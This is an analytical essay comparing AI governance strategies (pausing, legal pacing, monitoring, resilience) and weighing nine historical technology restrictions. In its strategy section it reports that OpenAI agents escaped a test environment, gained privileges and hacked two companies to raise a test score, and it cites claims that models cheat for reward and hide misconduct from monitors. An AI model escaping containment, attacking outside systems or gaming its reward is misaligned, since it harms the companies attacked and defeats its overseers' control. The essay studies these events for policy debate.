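The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A forecaster learns little from developers' decision to drop isolation because it was likely in both kinds of world. It would halve the 30% only if the first probability were about 0.40. The forecaster would then have to believe that, in a world where binding rules hold, developers would probably have kept isolation voluntarily, even with no penalty for dropping it and plenty to gain. Few people on either side seem to believe that.

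### Whether anyone would pass the law

The 30% applies only if a binding restriction is already in force. Critics can accept the calculation and reply that profit and rivalry also determine whether any government passes one. PauseAI concedes much of this in *Theory of Change*, saying that politicians who understood the risks "might still not want to slow down AI development" because of the economic and strategic benefits.

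To continue the illustration, suppose a binding pause had a 40% chance of becoming law and, once passed, a 30% chance of holding. The chance that it would both pass and hold was then 12%. Suppose the end of isolation leads a forecaster to lower the chance of passage to 20% and the chance of holding to 28%. The combined chance then falls by about half, to about 6%, even though the campaigners were right that voluntary isolation is weak evidence of how well binding laws hold.

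Governments could have required developers to keep their models offline and didn't, but hardly anyone was asking them to. Their inaction on isolation is therefore little evidence of how they respond to pressure, and a weak reason to cut the chance of passage so sharply. Their inaction on a pause is better evidence, because campaigners have publicly demanded one since March 2023 and no major government has imposed it.

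A law could also pass in a form that suits the AI companies. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 essay by PauseAI organisers, relayed the worry that the companies might set up a sham self-regulatory body and get it a seat on the panel that approves research. They could then block everyone else's work and continue their own under an exception for safety research. The commenter cited America's Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from the railways but which the railways may have used to suppress competition. PauseAI's organisers took the danger seriously and replied that they want a demand so clear that any tampering would be obvious, and members who know what to watch for.

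Governments also abandon agreements that are already in force. *AI breakout time* proposes a pause modelled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, under which every party would stay far enough from dangerous capabilities for the others to notice a violation in time. The essay attributes the deal's collapse to geopolitical and domestic political pressures largely unrelated to this design. That may be correct, but critics of a pause predict the same kinds of pressure, and inspections cannot stop a government from deciding to leave.

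The campaigners' best answer is that political pressure can change direction. Developers connected their models when AI seemed fairly harmless, and fear of AI may grow along with its capabilities. *The Feasibility of a Pause* suggests that serious incidents or mass unemployment could win over people who would never have considered a pause, and urges campaigners to have proposals ready for that moment. That moment would need to come while training still takes enough chips for inspectors to count.

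## Four strategies drawn from the same failure

Few people who write about AI risk expect isolation to contain a very capable AI, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some want governments to stop development before anyone builds a dangerous system, and others want laws that slow development. Some would leave models connected and focus on training and monitoring them better. Others would treat AI like any other powerful technology and protect the things it might damage. The history of isolation isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because each strategy also depends on a belief about AI that can't be tested against that history.

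They also have different failures in mind. From 2021, developers connected their models on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to keep locked. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in network software, gained extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios reported that they then hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skill. A law with penalties could have kept developers from connecting their models, but it would not by itself have made OpenAI's test environment more secure.

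### Stop before there is anything to contain

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments have to act before a superintelligence exists, because nobody could contain it afterwards. Soares repeated the argument in July 2026 in a clause-by-clause response to an open letter from employees of AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted his comments on the blog thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter suggested that society might need time to "develop security measures". Soares asked what good they would do and wrote of their "utter futility" once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest. He also asked how stronger oversight would solve the problem.

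Some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20%, and others put it above 90%. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. The comparison leaves out rivalry, since no single authority can close every AI laboratory the way one can close a bridge.

His argument depends on the premise that a superintelligence would defeat any safeguard people could have ready in time. The July breakout partly supports this, because agents far weaker than a superintelligence got past OpenAI's precautions. But it doesn't show that better precautions would have failed too.

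The main objection to stopping early is that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. A ban early enough to be safe might leave researchers with models too simple for them to learn what they need to know. Amodei made this point about the 2023 pause proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The models of 2023 could not deceive people well or act coherently in the world, so he thought studying their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

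But if developers can learn so much from today's models, they could stop here and study them for years. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't rely on this research, since they would use a pause to make people more intelligent. The main disagreement is over whether lessons learned from a weaker AI will still apply to a much stronger one, and Amodei is betting that enough of them will.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill based on this strategy, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

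### Pace development by law

The letter that Soares criticised, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was much more cautious. Its signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wanted the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

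An early copy of the letter carried 1,171 names, and thezvi soon counted 1,224. A tally thezvi quoted, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

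In September Amodei went further than the letter and called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

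1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

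ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines an American law based on five principles:

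1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a leading model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every such model. The government can block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. The law requires every leading company to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
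5. Companies may not train or deploy increasingly capable models unless their safety measures keep up.

Amodei suggested a speed limit under which a significantly more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. In a passage Gupta quotes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

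If each new model helps build the next, a 90-day wait limits the chain to about four models a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and Anthropic's own trial wait of 14 days would allow 26.

Four to six rounds a year could still bring enormous change if each round brought a large improvement. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A company might also get around the rule by dividing one large improvement into several small ones and arguing that no single model was significantly more capable than the last. The agency's power to extend the wait addresses Yoon's objection only if the agency is willing to use it.

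Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause by democracies alone, but not against one that China joined and inspectors could verify. Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, or explain why he thinks safe development is possible.

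Pacing may still be easier to negotiate. In a passage quoted by ABC News, Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A state that cheated on a speed limit would also gain less over its rivals than one that cheated on a complete halt, so a smaller penalty might deter it. But inspectors would find the cheating harder to detect, because legal training would continue alongside it. For China, Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment.

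### Would the industry be policing itself?

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it under threat of heavy fines.

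He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expected a relationship like that between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Karpf went too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at every leading company. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defecting company could endanger the public. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they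 obey the new rules, whereas companies trying to capture a regulator usually want the opposite.

Anthropic also isn't obviously trying to burden small competitors. Its earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The rules could still favour Anthropic over its large rivals if it already follows them and the others would have to change.

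Karpf's criticism of voluntary evaluation has held up better. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that by the time of the November essay, companies had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the pledge began to weaken within about three months, much as we would expect from the erosion argument. A legal requirement might prevent this, provided it defined the access precisely.

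Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, said that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a good test. One bill is a short record, but lobbying for a weak law is better evidence of what a company will accept than an essay in favour of a strong one.

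The charge of self-policing better fits a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Congress should instead create an expert agency, which would also protect data and encourage competition.

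Even an independent agency might not know which models to block. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams reported their warning that companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The waiting period partly avoids this problem because it would apply to a much more capable model whether or not a test found a danger.

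### Leave models connected and make them safer

Developers have mostly followed this strategy, as OpenAI did with its plugins and later with Operator. Amodei makes a strong case for it in his November essay, although he also wants pacing. He writes that a model's safeguards determine whether criminals can misuse it, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI would also be among the best defences against AI that others built carelessly.

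The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a more specific plan, which Mowshowitz describes in *Being Against Handoverism* on thezvi. People would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep the trustworthy ones more capable than the untrustworthy ones, so that the untrustworthy ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. For this to work, safety methods have to improve at least as fast as capabilities. Mowshowitz doubts that they will, but he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

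Staged release, however, starts too late if a company watches a model closely only from its release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the incidents of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. Supporters can reply that the first stage should be inside the laboratory, with monitoring from the beginning of training.

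Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main training methods behind ChatGPT, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. None of the available fixes is reliable yet, according to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security and governance needed to slow down more sharply later.

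Barak concedes much of this. He expects people to lose control quickly on the present path, and his plan needs a limit on the rate of progress, though he doesn't know how to set that limit. So at least in his version, better monitoring also requires some kind of pacing.

### Strengthen what AI might damage

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though they changed the world. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They expect AI's effects to spread slowly, as people and institutions learn to use it, and they favour making society more resilient.

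On this view, isolation ended because people adopted a useful product in the ordinary way, and the sensible response is to protect whatever a connected model can reach. Anthropic recommends several such protections alongside its proposed regulations. Companies that make DNA to order would screen for dangerous sequences, health agencies would watch for new outbreaks, and engineers would repair the software the internet runs on. These defences work no matter who built the AI behind an attack. A country can also adopt them without persuading its rivals to give anything up, which is an advantage over a pause.

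The strategy assumes that AI will change slowly enough for defenders to adapt. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that present judgements about its limits no longer matter. Anthropic itself says that defences against an AI that escapes human control are the least developed part of its list.

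Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a laboratory breakthrough changes little until it spreads, which happens slowly. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this reply, because the agents acted without anyone having to adopt them first. The attack's small economic cost fits their view better. Amodei's botnet forecast is a clearer test, since the 12 months he allowed end in September 2027. If no such attack occurs by then, that would somewhat support Narayanan and Kapoor, though less so if governments and companies had adopted strong restrictions in the meantime.

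| Strategy | What supporters infer from isolation | Extra premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before dangerous systems exist | Nobody could contain a superintelligence, so nobody should build one | No safeguard would be ready in time, and governments could enforce a ban | Safety methods that keep working as models become much stronger; states breaking a ban undetected |
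| Pace development by law | Companies won't hold back for long alone, so the law must restrain all of them | Developers would use the extra time to make AI safe, and regulators could tell when to slow them | Capabilities pulling further ahead of safeguards under such a law; companies weakening it through lobbying |
| Connect models and monitor them | People will connect useful models, so safety must come from training and monitoring | Safety methods improve at least as fast as capabilities | Models that learn to hide misconduct from monitors; worsening breakouts during testing |
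| Treat AI as an ordinary technology | Connection is normal adoption, so society should protect what models can reach | AI's effects spread slowly enough for defenders to adapt | A sudden jump in capabilities from AI that improves itself; an attack that overwhelms well-prepared defences |

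## Which technology restrictions lasted and which collapsed

Of nine restrictions on technologies other than AI, four have largely held, two have a mixed record, and three have eroded or collapsed. People who expect pauses and caps to fail often claim that restrictions on useful technologies do not last, and these nine cases are a rough test of that claim. All but one began as laws or treaties, so they also test the campaigners' reply that a binding restriction would hold where voluntary isolation did not.

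### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most aerosols in the late 1970s. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

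Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest was the American firm DuPont. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) says that by the mid-1980s DuPont had realised that global limits could create a more profitable market for substitutes it was well placed to make, and that it came to support the treaty. The prospect of limits also helped produce the substitutes that made those limits affordable. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely.

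The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, which made joining more attractive. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund to cover their costs. China and India joined soon after the fund was agreed, and every country has now ratified the treaty. Governments still pay into the fund, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes talks about how much it will need for 2027–2029.

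Cutting CFCs was an unusually good bargain. Harrison cites an estimate that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from carrying out the Montreal Protocol alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The largest economy therefore did better by cooperating whatever other countries did, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of superintelligence, but Harrison notes that countries are not behaving as if they believe it.

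Governments report their own production and trade figures, and no standing body of inspectors visits factories. But CFCs escape into the air, where any well-equipped scientist can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one variety, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2010. A second team traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. This kind of monitoring has to be maintained, and Refresher's *Ozónová vrstva sa hojí. Európu napriek tomu sužujú vysoké dávky ÚV žiarenia* reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, that the number of monitoring stations has fallen from 130 to 110.

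A legal exception has done more lasting damage than the illegal factories. The treaty does not limit CFCs and related chemicals that companies use as feedstocks, the raw material for other chemicals. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of feedstock production would leak and that production would decline. Production has instead risen, and about 3.6% now typically leaks. If that continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years late. Member governments postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. As the erosion argument describes, the exception looked harmless when governments granted it and grew afterwards.

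The ozone layer is still recovering under the treaty, though more slowly than it could have. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives expected recovery dates of around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that scientists blamed an unusually large polar vortex, a mass of cold air circling the pole. If the air had held as much CFC and similar gas as it did in 2000, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

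### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them. Its chokepoint is the material a bomb needs, highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

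In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

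Inspectors also missed secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. They had been visiting Iraq's declared sites for years when the 1991 Gulf War exposed its weapons programme. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden work in 2002. Inspections and sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits under a deal that the United States abandoned in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

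The treaty probably gets some credit that belongs to other causes. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s and gave up the idea in 1968. Harrison attributes this to the programme's cost, its limited value as a deterrent, and a public that had turned against it. American protection persuaded other governments that they could do without a bomb. But a hesitant government will find it easier to hold back if inspections show that its neighbours are holding back too.

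The United States and Russia also limited their own arsenals. New START, in force from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay under the cap anyway, though neither could check properly, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Two hostile states therefore limited a valuable military technology for over a decade, so rivalry doesn't make restraint impossible. But this limit was fairly easy to accept, since each side kept enough warheads to destroy the other.

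The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 members from making, holding or using chemical weapons. Its inspectors can visit any member state, and they monitor trade in the chemicals needed to make the weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013, kept using chemical weapons against its own people, and lost its voting rights in 2021. Russian agents used a banned nerve agent in England in 2018. Despite these serious breaches, large armies no longer plan around poison gas, as they did for most of the twentieth century. They also gave up a weapon of limited use, because gas is unpredictable and works badly against soldiers with protective equipment.

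The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, imposes a similar ban but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to sponsor the treaty, violated it by secretly running an enormous weapons programme, and the outside world learned the details from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect companies' trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the treaty. The contrast with chemical weapons supports their conclusion, though the comparison is imperfect because a biological weapons laboratory can be small and look much like a vaccine laboratory, which makes cheating easier as well as inspection harder.

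### Gene-splicing and human cloning

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) claims that all researchers observed the moratorium.

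A voluntary restriction on an exciting new field therefore held, but only briefly, and among a few scientists who mostly knew one another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, then made the Asilomar precautions a condition of its grants. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used genetic material the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. As experiments continued without the feared outbreaks, the NIH relaxed its rules, and most were much weaker by the early 1980s. The scientists had intended to adjust the limits to the evidence, so it is odd to count this relaxation as a failure.

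Few treaties set conditions for ending once they have done their job. Finke looked at eight, including the nuclear, biological and ozone agreements, and found none that did. Their exit terms mainly cover members that want to leave early.

Reproductive cloning, the birth of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, became a practical worry in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a cloned sheep. Dozens of countries banned it, but the United States has only state laws, and the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. Verification is also weak, because regulators in many countries license fertility clinics but nobody is looking for clones. Yet no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 reconstructed embryos, and a doctor who accepted such odds with human mothers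 would risk prison in much of the world. Hardly anyone has a strong reason to try, since infertile couples have better options. The bans have held for nearly thirty years, but they offer little guidance about a technology that many people badly want.

### American encryption controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and exporting it illegally could bring ten years in prison. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read the messages of foreign governments and criminals.

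In the 1990s, American companies could easily get permission to export software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using spare time on about 120 ordinary workstations. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machines 2^16 times as long, or over 1,400 years. Yet in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. Any fixed limit low enough for American intelligence to break the keys would soon have let other people break them too.

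By then the controls already had a worse problem, which was that strong encryption software had spread abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email strongly. Someone put it on the internet, and it soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Stopping him would have achieved little, because any user could make a perfect copy of the program for free.

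The law also required a licence to export PGP's code on a disk, but not in a printed book. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version to rebuild the software legally. A mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that such code was protected speech.

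Foreign programmers didn't need American code, since the mathematics was public. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing foreign sales to competitors because of US export rules, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect their customers' card numbers. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer encryption of any strength after a single review. Some reporting duties and restrictions on sanctioned countries remain, but people almost everywhere now use encryption that the old rules would have blocked.

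American encryption controls were legally binding and carried heavy criminal penalties. Large companies obeyed them, so for several years most foreign users had browsers with weak encryption, although anyone determined to use strong encryption could get it. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could exploit this to break into connections. The controls restricted companies with offices and shareholders, but did much less to stop the spread of programs that anyone could copy.

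Two centuries earlier, Britain had similarly failed to contain its new industrial technology by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government repealed the bans as futile. Britain's bans may have taken longer to fail because blueprints are harder to copy than software.

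### Landmines and supersonic flight

The landmine treaty came into force in 1999. Its members may not use, make, keep or trade anti-personnel mines, and they have destroyed tens of millions of them. But mines are cheap and any country with a modest arms industry can make them, so restricting a few suppliers would not stop production. Members report on their own stocks, and campaigners publish an annual survey of who complies. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

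In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, as its terms allow, because they feared a Russian invasion and the treaty did not bind Russia. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, where Russian forces were already laying mines, announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. About 160 countries remain members. The treaty held for a quarter of a century among countries that had little use for mines, but most members bordering Russia left once they thought they might need them.

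In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, to spare people the sonic boom. Compliance was easy to check, since a supersonic airliner is visible on radar and audible for miles. The ban kept airlines from offering some fast domestic routes, though Concorde burned so much fuel that it might not have made money on them anyway. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban within 180 days and to set a noise standard in its place within two years. A few months earlier the American company Boom had flown a test aircraft faster than sound and said that no audible boom reached the ground. If such aircraft work, the old ban forbids more than it needs to. Rivalry also played a part, since the order presented supersonic flight as a matter of American leadership.

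### What separates the cases

| Restriction | Instrument | Chokepoint | Verification | Benefit forgone | How long it held | How it was breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Treaty, 1987 | A few chemical companies | Self-reporting; air sampling | Cheap coolants, soon replaced | Since 1989 | Illegal production in China; leaks from exempt uses |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaty, 1968 | Enriched uranium and plutonium | IAEA inspections | A powerful deterrent | Since 1970 | North Korea's bomb; secret work in Iraq and Iran |
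| Chemical weapons | Treaty, 1993 | Some ingredients | International inspections | An unreliable weapon | Since 1997 | Syrian attacks; Russian poisoning in England |
| Reproductive cloning | National laws | Skilled embryologists, donated eggs | Clinic licensing in some countries | Very little | Since the late 1990s | No confirmed birth |
| Biological weapons | Treaty, 1972 | None | None | An unpredictable weapon | Since 1975, with huge breaches | Secret Soviet programme |
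| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' agreement, then grant conditions | Research funding | Local safety committees | Some delay to research | 1974 to the early 1980s | Relaxed as evidence came in |
| Strong encryption | Export licences | Large software companies | None for copying | Foreign sales | Until 2000 | Copied software, printed code, foreign products |
| Landmines | Treaty, 1997 | None | Self-reporting; campaigners' surveys | A cheap defensive weapon | Since 1999, for those who stayed | Five legal withdrawals |
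| Overland supersonic flight | Regulation, 1973 | Government control of airspace | Radar; the boom itself | A few fast routes | 52 years | Repeal ordered in 2025 |

Legal force alone does not explain which restrictions lasted. The campaigners are right that penalties can stop a company from dropping a restriction whenever it likes, but a government can still drop its own rules. The encryption and supersonic rules were among the most enforceable of the nine, since a national government could fine or imprison anyone who broke them, and the same government gave them up.

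Restrictions seem more likely to last when they control something physical. Officials can watch a CFC factory or a uranium-enrichment plant, but encryption spread despite restrictions because it is information. Outside checks also helped, even when they missed violations for years. Having a substitute for CFCs helped too, because it turned DuPont from an opponent of restrictions into a supporter. Leaving out the rival that members most fear puts a treaty at risk, as the landmine treaty shows, though the nuclear treaty has survived with three nuclear-armed states outside it.

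Nine cases can't establish any of this firmly. International bodies or scientists routinely checked compliance with three of the restrictions, on CFCs, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons, and all three are among the four that largely held. If checking made no difference, the chance of this would be 4 in 84, or about 5%. But the supersonic ban was also easy to check. Counting it gives four checked restrictions, of which three held, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 17% of the time. The table also has so many columns that some pattern in it will probably fit by luck. The cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties influenced one another.

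*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists earlier agreements as precedents for its clauses. It rightly presents them as evidence that similar mechanisms are feasible, but not as a guarantee that they would work for AI.

### Abandoned projects and unwanted ones

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has a longer list, with dozens of technologies that people delayed or gave up. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most of them stopped. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Japan's rulers suppressed firearms for some 250 years.

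Maas argues that such lists are probably too short because weapons that were planned but never built get little attention, and sometimes no record of them survives. Historians who notice them tend to assume that they would never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people expected at the time, and better than one would expect from self-interest alone.

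But many of his examples have little to do with people avoiding a technology because it was dangerous. Electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because American men thought petrol cars more masculine. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These cases refute the idea that every useful technology arrives as soon as it can, but they provide much less evidence about whether a government could deliberately stop one that companies were already selling.

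The opposite bias comes from counting bans on things that few people wanted. AI Impacts, a research group, tries to avoid this in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by collecting only cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm to others. It has investigated three. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Several countries have rejected nuclear power at a cost of billions of dollars a year. And during the covid pandemic, drug companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines faster, although this might have saved many thousands of lives.

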